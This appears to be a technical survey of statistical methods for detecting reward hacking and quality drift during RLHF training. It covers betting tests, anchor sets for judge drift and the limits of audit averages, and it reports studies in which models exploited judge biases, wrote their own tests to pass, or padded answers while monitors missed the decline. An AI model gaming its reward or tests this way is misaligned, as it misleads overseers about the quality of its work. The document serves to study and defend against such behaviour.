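The gain depended heavily on which model supplied the predictions. With a fixed weight of 1, the alarm came at step 528 with the weakest predictor, almost no better than with labels alone, and at step 461 with GPT-4.1. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the best weight from the previous 60 steps, and these alarms then came earlier, at steps 509 and 450. The weight has to come from past data because choosing it after seeing the current labels would bias the estimate.

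### Choosing which outputs to label

An auditor can save more labels by choosing which outputs to grade. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) considers a developer who has updated a model and wants to know whether its accuracy improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance. A prompt counts as +1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. An AI judge first estimates the probability of each outcome for every prompt. People then label one prompt at a time until betting tests reach a decision, with at most a 5% chance that it is wrong.

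Neyman allocation, the standard way to focus labels on the prompts the judge is least sure about, minimises the variance of the estimate but works badly with bets. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version answers a prompt correctly. Neyman allocation labels this prompt about a sixth as often as one where the judge gives each version a 40% chance of being the only one right. Because the correction divides by the labelling probability, a label that contradicts the judge on the first prompt would cause a very large loss. The bettor has to keep every stake small in case this happens, even if it never does. The first prompt limits the stake to about an eleventh of what the uncertain one would allow.

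Zhou and colleagues instead select each prompt for labeling with a probability at least proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the judge's prediction. They compared the methods on simulated pools of 3,000 prompts and on four model updates from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test whose answer key stood in for human labels. The table gives the average number of labels relative to their design.

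| Method | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues' design | 1 | 1 |
| Random prompts, with the judge's correction | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Random prompts, no judge | 2.45 | 5.41 |
| Neyman allocation, with the judge's correction | 6.49 | 9.47 |

On EVOUNA, a collection of answers that people marked right or wrong, random labelling without a judge took 2.39 times as many labels as the new design. Most of the reduction comes from correcting with a judge, which an auditor can also do when labelling at random.

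The judge on MMLU-Pro was Claude Opus 5.5, and the models were older versions of Llama and Mistral. A developer training a frontier model has no judge that much stronger than the model. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Dorner and co-authors that correcting a judge's scores with a random labeled sample saves at most half the labels when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Even with a very accurate judge, their design can still need hundreds of labels. In the hardest simulated case, where the gain in accuracy exceeded the tolerance by 0.02, it needed 1,535 labels with an 84% accurate judge and 518 with a 99.9% accurate one.

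This method compares two fixed models, so it is better suited to following up on an alarm than to routine monitoring. For example, after a CUSUM alarm at checkpoint 12, the auditor could use it to decide whether checkpoint 12 is worse than checkpoint 5.

### When the cheap score is the reward

None of the models monitored in these experiments was trained to score well with the cheap judge. GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* tests the monitors in a Python library, using a simulation in which people label 40 of every 160 outputs. The prediction-powered monitor detects an abrupt drift faster and more reliably than a monitor that uses labels alone. But the simulation explicitly fixes the correlation between cheap and true scores at 0.85 before and after the drift. If training maximises the cheap score, the correlation may fall just when the drift begins.

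There is some direct evidence that agreement between proxy and gold scores falls during training. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, checked every 50 steps how often the proxy agreed with a gold model on the current model's own outputs. Agreement fell, and it fell faster for smaller reward models. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trained a model on legal questions, the rolling correlation between proxy and true reward stayed near zero and often dipped below it while the proxy reward climbed. That correlation was already low early in the run, so this case shows that agreement can be very poor, but not that it declined at the onset. High agreement on other models' outputs also doesn't rule out reward hacking. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found that reward models with high accuracy on such outputs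 but low accuracy on the trained model's own outputs tended to cause reward hacking.

The figures from Dai and colleagues in the first section show roughly how much less the proxy helps when it agrees less with gold. If each scorer picks either side equally often, the proxy's 75.91% agreement with gold on familiar responses corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52, and its 58.10% agreement on unfamiliar ones to about 0.16. By the variance formula above, 100 human labels combined with the proxy would be as precise as about 134 labels alone on familiar responses, and about 103 on unfamiliar ones. With a fixed weight of 1, the figure for unfamiliar responses would fall to 57.

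An adaptive weight limits this loss, but it lags because it is estimated from earlier audits. Suppose the correlation drops from 0.7 to 0.2 while the auditor is still using the best weight for 0.7. The 100 labels are then worth about as much as 84 labels without the proxy, so using the proxy makes the audit slightly worse. These figures are calculated rather than measured, since none of these studies ran a prediction-powered monitor on a model that was training against its cheap score. The false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on them, because the proxy's prediction drops out of the expected payoff whatever its correlation with gold. An auditor should therefore plan for the number of labels needed without the proxy.

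The correction is essential. In the forest-cover experiment, using the predictions without it caused an early alarm. In an overoptimized run, omitting it would probably delay or prevent the alarm, because a proxy that scores the outputs too highly would hide the decline.

*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) offers an alternative that bets on the predictions directly and gains power even when they are inaccurate. But drawing conclusions about the average gold label requires assuming that outputs with the same gold label keep the same distribution of cheap scores or other inputs. Overoptimization violates this assumption because the model learns to produce bad outputs with high proxy scores. In a training run, I would give up the extra power and keep the correction.

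Retraining the proxy can restore some agreement with gold. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) retrained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far and restarted the language model each time. The gap between proxy and gold narrowed over successive rounds, though by less each time. The improvement may not last long within a round. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, updates realigned a proxy that predicted only numerical scores, but in every round training overoptimized it again within 200 steps, which is four checkpoints in the running example.

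A judge that isn't used in the reward is probably a better cheap score. It may still share the proxy's blind spots, as the members of Dai and colleagues' ensembles did, so the auditor should measure how well it agrees with the graders at every audit.

### "Who Drifted": the system or the judge?

Many teams replace human graders with a strong AI judge. If the judge's scores fall, either the model has become worse or the judge has changed, perhaps because its provider released a new version. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates these cases with anchors, which are items that people labelled before monitoring began. The current judge regularly rescores a randomly chosen anchor. Because the anchors and their human labels never change, only a change in the judge can shift the average gap between its scores and the labels.

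Two sets of betting tests run side by side. The system tests look for a fall in the judge's scores on new outputs, using a cheaper judge on every output and the prediction-powered correction. The anchor tests look for a change in the judge's gap from the human labels, in either direction. A guard window of W items then decides the verdict:

- judge, if the anchor tests raise an alarm and the system tests either raise none or raise theirs no more than W items earlier
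- system, if the system tests raise an alarm and no anchor alarm comes before it or within the next W items
- none, if neither raises an alarm

When both alarms fall within the window, the rule treats the judge as the cause, because a changed judge makes the system alarm unreliable. A real decline at the same time therefore stays unconfirmed until someone recalibrates the judge. If the judge has not changed, the chance of wrongly treating it as the cause stays below a chosen limit, here 10%, however wide the window is.

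Li tested the method on about 1,500 assistant responses from HelpSteer2 and about 1,500 summaries of Reddit posts from TL;DR, both with human ratings. Each run drew a stream of 1,200 items with a change at item 300, and each setting had 60 runs. In the main configuration, the method used 200 anchors and scored one after every five items.

Two of the changes were real changes to an AI judge. In one, a newer Gemini model replaced the original judge and raised most scores slightly, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The anchor tests detected this in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR, typically after about 500 items. With 50 anchors and a check every 20 items, they detected it in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. The rule never attributed the change to the system, partly because the system tests can detect only falling scores and the new judge was more lenient.

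The other change was a harder test of attribution. Li told the same judge to be strict and to choose the lower score when in doubt. This lowered scores by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR, making healthy outputs look worse. Half of the 120 runs on each dataset also included a real decline in the system.

| Guard window (items) | HelpSteer2, correct verdicts | TL;DR, correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
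| 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

Every error attributed a change in the judge to the system. Such errors happen when the system tests accumulate evidence much faster than the anchor tests. In a test that artificially lowered the judge's scores, sparse anchors caused this error in 98 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2. A wider window reduces these errors without requiring more labels, but the team has to wait longer before it can attribute a change to the system.

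Li also ran an ordinary rolling z-test on the same anchor scores, checking at the 5% level after every observation. It raised a false alarm on 75% of drift-free streams from HelpSteer2 and 67% of those from TL;DR, compared with 3% of each for the betting tests. This is the repeated-looks problem again, and it makes the z-test's quick detections hard to trust. On HelpSteer2, 16 of the z-test's 60 alarms came before the change happened. A Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, kept false alarms to 8% and 3% after calibration, but it detected the new judge version in only 8% and 40% of runs.

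The main configuration cost about 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge score every item. The cheap judge contributed 0.125 to this figure, the strong judge's sample of new outputs 0.30, and the anchors 0.20. A configuration that cost 0.21 on the same scale missed most declines in the system. These figures include calls to the AI judges but not the human work of labelling the anchors.

The system tests also showed that pooling can hide a decline confined to one topic and rubric. Li lowered quality on one rubric (helpfulness) in one topic (creative writing), choosing outputs that the cheap judge overrated. A pooled test of helpfulness across all topics never detected the mild version of this decline, even when the strong judge scored 30% of items. Separate tests for each combination of topic and rubric detected it in about half of the runs at a 20% sampling rate and nearly three-quarters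 at 30%, even though the false-alarm budget was split among 30 tests.

Even separate tests can't make up for an uninformative cheap score. The cheap judge's correlation with the strong judge was 0.81 for helpfulness but only 0.23 for verbosity. Under the variance formula, a correlation of 0.23 saves at most about 5% of labels. Li's system tests detected almost no declines in verbosity.

Anchors also cannot reveal when a language model learns to exploit a frozen reward model during training. They show whether a judge has changed, but a frozen reward model's scores on the anchors stay the same whatever new kinds of outputs the language model produces. Only gold labels on current outputs can reveal the exploitation.

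### Anchors for human graders

Human graders can change too. They get tired, learn the task, leave the team or receive new instructions. Grading against a fixed reference answer helps when a grader becomes stricter about everything, since they will mark down both answers. It doesn't help when graders' tastes change. If they lose patience with long answers and the model writes longer answers than the references, its win rate falls even though the model hasn't changed.

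Li's method can be applied to human graders if the auditor mixes old comparisons, called anchors, into each audit without identifying them to the graders. Several careful graders should agree on a label for each anchor in advance. Li could calculate the baseline gap exactly from the original judge's saved scores, but people don't always repeat their own verdicts. The auditor should therefore have the ordinary graders label all the anchors at the start and use their average gap from the agreed labels as the baseline. The anchor set must be large enough that graders don't remember the items, and it must include the kinds of outputs the model now produces.

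The difficulty is that this check needs many labels. Suppose that graders normally disagree with the agreed label on 20% of anchors, equally often in each direction, and that a change in taste lowers win rates by 0.10. With the earlier threshold of ln 200, the main audit of 100 labels would raise an alarm after about three checkpoints, while 20 anchors per audit would take about 11 checkpoints. To raise an alarm as quickly as the main audit, the auditor would need about 80 anchors at every checkpoint, which nearly doubles the grading work.

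Saving most of the anchors for after an alarm is cheaper. The auditor can then send graders 400 anchors mixed with 400 new outputs from the current checkpoint. The average gap on the anchors has a standard error of about 0.022, so a change of 0.10 in the graders would be obvious and one of 0.05 would be just detectable. A few anchors in every routine audit still help catch a mistake in new instructions or a single grader whose verdicts have changed sharply.

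A gap on the anchors may mean that the graders have learned to notice errors the original graders missed, rather than that they have become worse. In that case the agreed labels are out of date, so Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically. After relabelling, the auditor has to regrade saved outputs from healthy checkpoints to remeasure the healthy win rate, which was 0.60 under the old standard.

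## How fast drift has appeared in training runs, and how detectors performed

The running example assumes that the win rate falls by 0.01 per checkpoint. We can use experiments published in 2026 to check whether real runs decline slowly enough for audits to catch them. In nearly all of these experiments, the "gold" labels come from a stronger AI model or an automatic test, and people graded at most a small sample. The trained models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

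### Shortcuts that spread between two checkpoints

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a model's judge a known flaw to find out exactly when the model starts to exploit it. In their training environment, CHERRL, an AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric (a written list of criteria). A second judge adds 0.5 if it finds one particular irrelevant feature, such as a favoured word or a sentence praising the answer. The total is the proxy reward, and the first judge's score alone is the gold reward.

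Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, with four different biases for each. Six of the eight runs learned the shortcut. The team dated the onset to the first step at which two smoothed measures both passed their thresholds: the average gap between proxy and clean scores (thresholds of 0.08 to 0.12) and the share of top-scoring outputs that used the shortcut (15% to 30%). They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

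| Tasks | Favoured feature | Onset (step) | Range over the 12 threshold pairs | Final benchmark score, points below a model trained without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 4.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 3.0 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 6.0 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 6.0 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 11.3 |
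| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 9.6 |

In four of the six runs, the onset under the strictest thresholds came less than 15 steps after the onset under the loosest. With audits every 50 steps, the whole transition could happen between two audits. In the health run that favoured particular words, the shortcut's share of top-scoring outputs rose from 20% at step 93 to 60% at step 111. In all but one run, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset.

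The fixed format was the exception, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. It was probably harder for the model to write. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed format 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time.

These shares overstate how common the shortcuts were, because they count only outputs with a proxy score of at least 0.99, and the bonus makes such scores easier to reach. Quality also changed much less than style. If the final losses in the table had come all at once, with 100 labels per checkpoint, the formula for a sudden step would give a detection delay of about two checkpoints for the 11.3-point loss and 29 checkpoints for the 3.0-point loss.

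The auditor would also not have the unbiased run for comparison. Before training, the model scored 42.8 on the health benchmark. The runs that learned blessing phrases and particular words finished at 43.2 and 44.4, so an alarm for falling below the starting level would not have gone off. The other four runs finished below their starting levels.

Onset came earlier when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this tendency over the first 60 steps, before any run had begun to exploit its judge. Onset came by step 116 for the three features with the strongest tendency, and at step 460 or later for the two with the weakest. A larger bonus also made onset earlier. In the health run with favoured words, it came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0.

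The model never learned to use blessing phrases on instruction tasks or the fixed format on health questions. The researchers suspect that it produced them too rarely for the reward to reinforce them before training ended, so longer training might have changed the result. If a run ends without the model exploiting the judge, that is therefore weak evidence that the judge has no exploitable flaw.

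The clean score has been checked only lightly against human grades. Two of the researchers graded outputs from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the AI judge's by 0.095 on average. That difference is close to the gap thresholds used to define the onset, although random errors in single scores would mostly cancel in an average over many outputs.

### An agent that reads the training log

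The same team built a detector that needs no gold labels. It is a language-model agent that receives a run's log of prompts, outputs, rubrics and proxy scores, but not the clean scores or the injected bias. It compares early and late outputs, guesses at a shortcut, counts how often the shortcut appears at different steps, and narrows down the step where it began to spread.

The best version missed the reference onset by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. Its largest error was 82 steps, on the gradual format run, where its estimate still fell within the reference range. General coding agents with the same files had average errors of 33 to 70 steps. Two simpler monitors read three outputs from each of 16 steps and the model's written reasoning. Neither flagged any of the three health runs. Giving one monitor the proxy scores did not help.

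Analysing a run cost about five cents, so such an agent is attractive after an alarm, when the auditor has to choose a checkpoint to return to. There is much less evidence that it could raise the alarm itself. It read complete logs, so it could see the fully developed shortcut before looking for the onset, which an agent monitoring a run during training could not do. In one exploratory trial with a different model, the agent looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints and put the onset at step 631 instead of 116. All six test runs contained a shortcut, so the results give no false-alarm rate. Testing the agent on the two runs in which nothing went wrong would have been a useful first step towards estimating one.

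### Repeated runs of the same recipe

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tested how predictable the onset of drift is, using 325 training runs on programming problems. If drift always began at about the same step, a developer could learn that step from one run and stop the next in time. The study trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, which could earn full reward either by solving a problem or by exploiting a loophole. The loophole let the model write its own tests in most runs, and pass by memorising the examples in the prompt in the others. Hidden tests showed which solutions were real, so these labels did not depend on an AI judge.

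Deng and colleagues defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the outputs exploited the loophole. That is late for an auditor, because the problem is obvious by then. The runs were also short. Those of the larger model with the self-written tests averaged 193 steps, enough for only three or four audits spaced 50 steps apart.

The researchers trained the larger model ten times on each of eight recipes, which differed in prompt order, learning rate and number of answers per prompt. They repeatedly split each set of ten runs in half and used the median onset of one half to predict that of the other. The average error was 23.5%. If onsets are normally distributed, this implies a standard deviation across runs of about 40% of the median onset. With a median onset at step 150, about one run in six would start to drift before step 90.

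SimHack is a simulator designed to predict the onset without running the recipe. It assigns each prompt separate probabilities for a correct answer, an exploit and any other failure, then uses them to draw simulated answers. It then adjusts the probabilities for all prompts, using effects learned from ten runs of the smaller model. Its average error for the median onset was 11.3%, less than half the error of estimates from five real runs.

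The comparison slightly favors the simulator. When a random split puts the early runs in one half, the late runs end up in the other, so the two halves differ from each other by about twice as much as either differs from the full set. A perfect prediction of the median of all ten runs would have had an error of about 12%. SimHack was therefore about as accurate as this test could show, but the test doesn't show that simulation is better than real runs.

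For planning audits, the early end of the distribution matters more than the median. SimHack's estimate of the step that 80% of runs pass before the exploit becomes dominant was hardly better than an estimate from five real runs (a loss of 0.079 against 0.083, with overestimates penalised more heavily). SimHack was more useful for comparing recipes. In real training, four prompt orders chosen with its help delayed the onset by an average of 97% compared with four standard orders. Starting with easy prompts and drawing more answers per prompt each made the onset earlier.

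Some models that exploited the loophole more often at first took longer to reach an exploit rate of one half, so a single audit before training can't replace audits during it.

### Two measured declines

The best data for the delay formulas come from Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions with an AI judge, GPT-4o mini, as the proxy. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so they used it only for these checks.

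In both runs of the 8-billion-parameter model, the gold score rose and then fell. On medical questions, it peaked at 31.2% at step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell by 21.5 points between about step 200 and step 600. The declines are about 0.6 and 2.7 points per 50 steps, so the running example's decline of 1 point per 50 steps lies between them.

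The table uses the cube-root formula with b = ln 200, audits every 50 steps, and σ = 0.5, which treats each label as one pass-or-fail verdict. The calculation assumes a linear decline from the peak and no noise between checkpoints.

| Run | Labels per checkpoint | Delay in checkpoints | Step of the alarm | Points lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 100 | 4.8 | 440 | 13 |
| Science | 400 | 3.0 | 350 | 8 |
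| Medical | 100 | 13.4 | 910 | 8 |
| Medical | 400 | 8.4 | 660 | 5 |

An ordinary audit would detect the science decline well before step 600, though more than half the damage would already be done. It would miss the medical decline, which would take about 640 labels per checkpoint to detect by step 600. If healthy checkpoints differ with ω = 0.02, no number of labels would quite be enough to detect it by then. The real delays are probably somewhat longer than these estimates, because each peak is the highest of about 30 noisy evaluations and so overstates the fall.

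In the science run, a chart of answer length would have shown that something was wrong without any gold labels. Late in training, every answer reached the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

Yang and colleagues mainly wanted to slow the decline. Their method ignores a random part of each rubric at every training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion isn't always rewarded. Dropping about half of the criteria reduced the science model's loss from 21.5 points to 16.4. But a slower decline takes longer to detect, so the method helps most when nobody is auditing the run. With 100 labels per checkpoint, the formula gives a loss of about 12 points by the time of an alarm, compared with 13 without the method.

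Nearly all the settings were run only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance. In the paper's main comparison, dropping half the criteria raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average gold score on medical questions from 23.2% to 26.2%, but a second run with half the criteria dropped averaged 23.1%. The larger differences on science questions are harder to explain by chance, and gold scores fell from their peaks at all three model sizes on both subjects.

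### A fall that may be mostly noise

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) uses audits of the same size as the running example. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to gain administrator rights on deliberately misconfigured Linux machines. A program checked each success by reading a file that only the administrator can open. Every 100 steps, the researchers tested the model 100 times on machines whose passwords, file names and vulnerable programs did not occur in training.

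The four runs used different rewards. All of them rewarded success, and some added a bonus for finishing in few rounds, for low running time, or for both. In all four runs, success stayed high throughout on the training machines but fell from its peak on the held-out machines.

| Reward | Best checkpoint | Step 1,000 | Fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 88% | 83% | 1.0 |
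| With round bonus | 90% | 75% | 2.8 |
| With time bonus | 90% | 87% | 0.7 |
| With both bonuses | 87% | 79% | 1.5 |

The falls that Normann and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the training machines could come largely from selection, because the first column gives the best of ten audits. If a model's success rate stayed constant at 83%, its best audit would be about 6 points above its last on average. The four falls average just under 8 points, only slightly more. Even a fall as large as the one to 75% would appear in about 1 in 60 runs with no decline, and the chance of seeing at least one in four such runs is about 6%.

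A comparison at step 1,000 avoids this selection effect. At that step, the round bonus lowered success by 8 points whether or not the reward also included the time bonus. The two comparisons combined are about two standard errors from zero. Normann and colleagues also found that models trained with the round bonus often tried familiar attacks in the first round, before looking for any sign that they would work. The bonus plausibly did some harm, but 100 tests every 100 steps are too few to show when the harm began. Charting all ten audits would use more of the evidence than comparing the best with the last.

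### Stopping after two declines, in a simulator

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive detection figures, all from simulated training runs. The system is meant for companies that train models for many customers on shared hardware. It stops a run when the evaluation score falls twice in a row, keeps the best checkpoint and gives the processors to another job.

In the simulation, 60% of the RLHF runs overoptimized and 40% were healthy. EvalStop caught 99.3% of the overoptimizing runs and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Of the runs it stopped, 98.3% were overoptimizing. When the evaluation noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as the label noise in an audit of 100 outputs, EvalStop caught 88.9% of the overoptimizing runs and stopped 7.2% of the healthy ones.

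These results seem to contradict the earlier calculation that two declines in a row turn up in 99.9% of healthy runs with 40 audits, but the simulated runs made false alarms less likely. EvalStop checked each run only about six times, after every 15% of training, and the healthy runs kept improving to the end, which makes two successive declines unlikely. If their scores had levelled off, noise alone would have produced two successive declines in about half of them, even with six checks. The overoptimizing runs lost 0.10 to 0.30 after their peak, far more than the medical model of Yang and colleagues did.

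Checking after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, compared with 10% for the usual spacing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent evaluation can save more computing time than it uses, but they don't give the false-alarm rate at that spacing, which is probably higher than at the usual one. The figures show only how well the rule fits the curves they assumed, and they name a replay on real training records as the most important missing test.

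A detector that watched for the training loss to level off caught only 38% of the overoptimizing runs and stopped 25% of the healthy ones. The loss levelled off at similar points in both kinds of run. The researchers built the simulator to behave this way, but the behavior fits the usual pattern of overoptimization, so this result is more likely than the others to carry over to real training runs.

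### Retraining the reward model

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found that retraining the reward model narrows the gap between proxy and gold. It compared several ways of retraining over four rounds, repeating most set-ups eight times. The language model had 410 million parameters, most of the reward models had 70 million, and a reward model with 7 billion replaced human graders. Each round added preferences for 1,000 prompts and then trained the language model for 6,000 steps.

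Retraining the reward model helped most at high KL distance. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold score fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth. Training the reward model on labels from every round worked better than using only the newest labels or a fixed-size sample. Averaging the scores of old and new reward models was no better than using the newest model alone. A little overoptimization remained even after the fourth round.

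The language model's starting point mattered just as much. Restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable. When the researchers instead continued from the latest model, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a blend of earlier weights worked better on average but did not fix the worst cases. So a corrected reward model does not by itself repair a model that has drifted far, which is a strong reason to go back to a checkpoint from before the decline.

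### When people did the grading

Human evidence on the speed of drift is older and much sparser. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts, optimizing a series of them to different degrees against one reward model. People then compared the summaries with reference summaries, much as in the running example. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavy optimization, people liked the summaries less and less, while the reward model predicted the opposite. This is direct human evidence of the rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues later charted with a model as the grader. However, it shows how quality depends on the amount of optimization, not how many steps a single run takes to decline.

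In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models and language models about once a week with new human comparisons. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, they did this because their reward models had been trained on too few high-scoring answers to rate them reliably, and they restarted from the original fine-tuned model each time.

Meta followed a similar weekly schedule for Llama 2 in 2023, collecting more than a million human comparisons, mainly to train reward models. It trained five successive RLHF versions. To save money and time, the developers first compared candidate models using the latest reward model's scores, and had people evaluate only the major versions. Human grades spaced that far apart can show that one version is worse than the last, but not when drift began within a training run.

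## Failures that an average audit score misses

All the charts so far track the average win rate, so they can detect only failures that lower it. Some serious failures barely lower it. They may be too rare to appear among 100 labels, affect only a few kinds of prompt, or look like improvements to the graders. Statistical methods can help a great deal with failures limited to a few kinds of prompt, less with rare failures, and hardly at all with outputs that mislead the graders.

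### One dangerous output in a thousand

If one output in 1,000 contains dangerous medical advice from some checkpoint onwards, the win rate falls by at most 0.001, a fiftieth of an audit's standard error. A dangerous answer that loses also gets the same label as a dull one that loses, and a confident dangerous answer may even win. Graders therefore need to flag serious failures separately.

Flags help only if a failure gets into the sample. With failure rate p, n labels per checkpoint and T checkpoints, the chance of seeing no failure at all is

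(1 − p)^(nT)

For p = 1 in 1,000 and n = 100, this gives:

| Checkpoints audited since the failure began | Labels | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 14% |
| 40 | 4,000 | 2% |

A single audit misses the problem nine times out of ten, and ten audits, which cover 500 training steps, still miss it more than a third of the time.

A clean record still puts a limit on the failure rate. After N labels without a failure, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

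(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20)/N ≈ 3/N

If an audit of 100 labels finds no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 labels with no failures, which is three-quarters of the label budget for the whole run. Those labels come from many checkpoints, so the 1-in-1,000 bound applies only to the average failure rate across them. If the failures began at the latest checkpoint, only that checkpoint's 100 labels count, and the bound is still 3%.

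Unusually, the auditor can check this bound repeatedly without raising its error rate above 5%. The bound can be wrong only if the first 3/p or so labels contain no failures, where p is the true failure rate, and the chance of that is at most 5%. This guarantee no longer holds if the auditor restarts the count after each failure.

### Counting the gaps between failures

Some failures occur at a low rate even in a healthy model. Suppose a healthy model cites a nonexistent source in one of every 1,000 outputs, and each audit checks 100 outputs. A chart of the failure rate per audit would be nearly useless, because about nine audits in ten would show no failures and a single failure would put the rate at ten times its healthy level.

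Factories and hospitals often chart the number of items between failures instead, and treat an unusually short gap as a warning. Here the healthy average is 1,000 outputs. If the alarm sounds for any gap of ten outputs or fewer, each healthy gap has about a 1% chance of triggering it. A healthy run has about four failures, so its false-alarm risk is about 4%. But if the failure rate rises tenfold, to 1 in 100, only about one gap in ten is short enough to trigger the alarm, so it takes about 1,000 labels on average to sound.

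This chart has the same weakness as Shewhart's, since it uses only one gap at a time. A bet that accumulates evidence detects a rise sooner. If the bet is designed to detect a tenfold rise, the likelihood ratio multiplies the bettor's wealth by 10 after a failure and by 0.991 after a clean output. Once the rate has risen tenfold, the log of the wealth grows by an average of 0.014 per label, so an e-detector with the same 800-fold threshold as before needs about 480 labels, or five checkpoints. If the failure rate only doubles, even a bet designed for that change needs about 17,000 labels, more than four runs.

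The best way to catch rare failures is to supplement random samples with targeted ones. An automatic screen could score 10,000 outputs from a checkpoint and send the 100 most suspicious to graders. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the 10,000 outputs would contain about ten failures. If the screen puts 80% of them in that 100, graders will typically see eight, whereas a random sample of 100 would usually contain none. Outputs with very high proxy scores also deserve extra attention, because a model that has learned a shortcut tends to get its highest scores by using it.

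A screen mostly finds the kinds of failure its developers anticipated, so part of the audit should remain a random sample. The 3/N bound applies only to that sample.

### Failures on one kind of prompt

Suppose 5% of the audit prompts are about tax, and the win rate on them drops from 0.60 to 0.20. The overall win rate falls by only 0.02. An audit of 100 labels per checkpoint would take about 66 checkpoints to detect that drop, by the formula for a sudden step with b = ln 200.

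Each audit includes about five tax prompts, and a separate chart for those five would detect the drop in a little over three checkpoints. If a fall affects a share f of the prompts, the evidence in the pooled average is proportional to f², while the evidence in the group's own labels is proportional to f. The separate chart therefore gathers evidence 1/f times as fast, which here means 20 times. (With only five labels per audit, the auditor should use the exact win/loss probabilities instead of a normal approximation.)

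Monitoring 20 topics this way requires 20 tests, and dividing the false-alarm budget equally among them raises the threshold b by ln 20 ≈ 3.0, from 5.3 to 8.3. The delay for the tax prompts grows from 3.3 checkpoints to 5.2, still far below 66.

Separate topic charts are much slower than a pooled chart when quality falls on all prompts at once. Each topic's chart has only a twentieth of the labels and a higher threshold, so it takes about 31 times as long to detect a sudden drop. An auditor should therefore run both kinds of chart, splitting the false-alarm budget equally between the pooled chart and the topic charts. When quality drifts by 0.01 per checkpoint on all prompts, this split slows the pooled chart by less than half a checkpoint. Li's tests of AI judges, described earlier, also favoured separate charts when a decline affected a single topic.

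Dividing prompts by each combination of topic, language and length could easily produce 200 groups, so each audit would average half a label per group. The auditor can label extra prompts from small but important groups, as long as they give those labels less weight in the overall average.

### How often averages hide failures

There is little direct evidence on how often this happens during RLHF. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) compared responses to the same 64 prompts at successive checkpoints. The data include 61 checkpoint evaluations from 12 settings (mostly PPO variants) and 1,920 prompt-level transitions. A transition counted as reward hacking if the proxy score rose and an AI judge's helpfulness score fell.

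In 3 of the 12 settings (25%, 95% interval 0% to 50%), the checkpoint averages showed no reward hacking although some individual prompts did. In one of the three, the hidden failure was a single transition out of 128.

Some of the prompt-level failures were clearly real. In one case, a response about tax software changed from recommending H&R Block and TurboTax to recommending "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The proxy score rose, while one judge's score fell from 6 to 2 and the other's from 7 to 4.

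Many of the others could be noise. The models were about the size of GPT-2, each judge scored each response only once, and any change larger than 0.00000001 counted as a rise or a fall. The proxy rose while the judge's score fell in 127 transitions, but the reverse happened in 122. If training were systematically exploiting the proxy, the first number should be clearly larger.

Abahana also concludes that the failures concentrated on particular prompts, since 38 of the 64 prompts had more than one failure. But scattering the 127 failures at random would also leave about 38 such prompts. The worst prompt had five failures, and random scattering would typically give the worst prompt about six.

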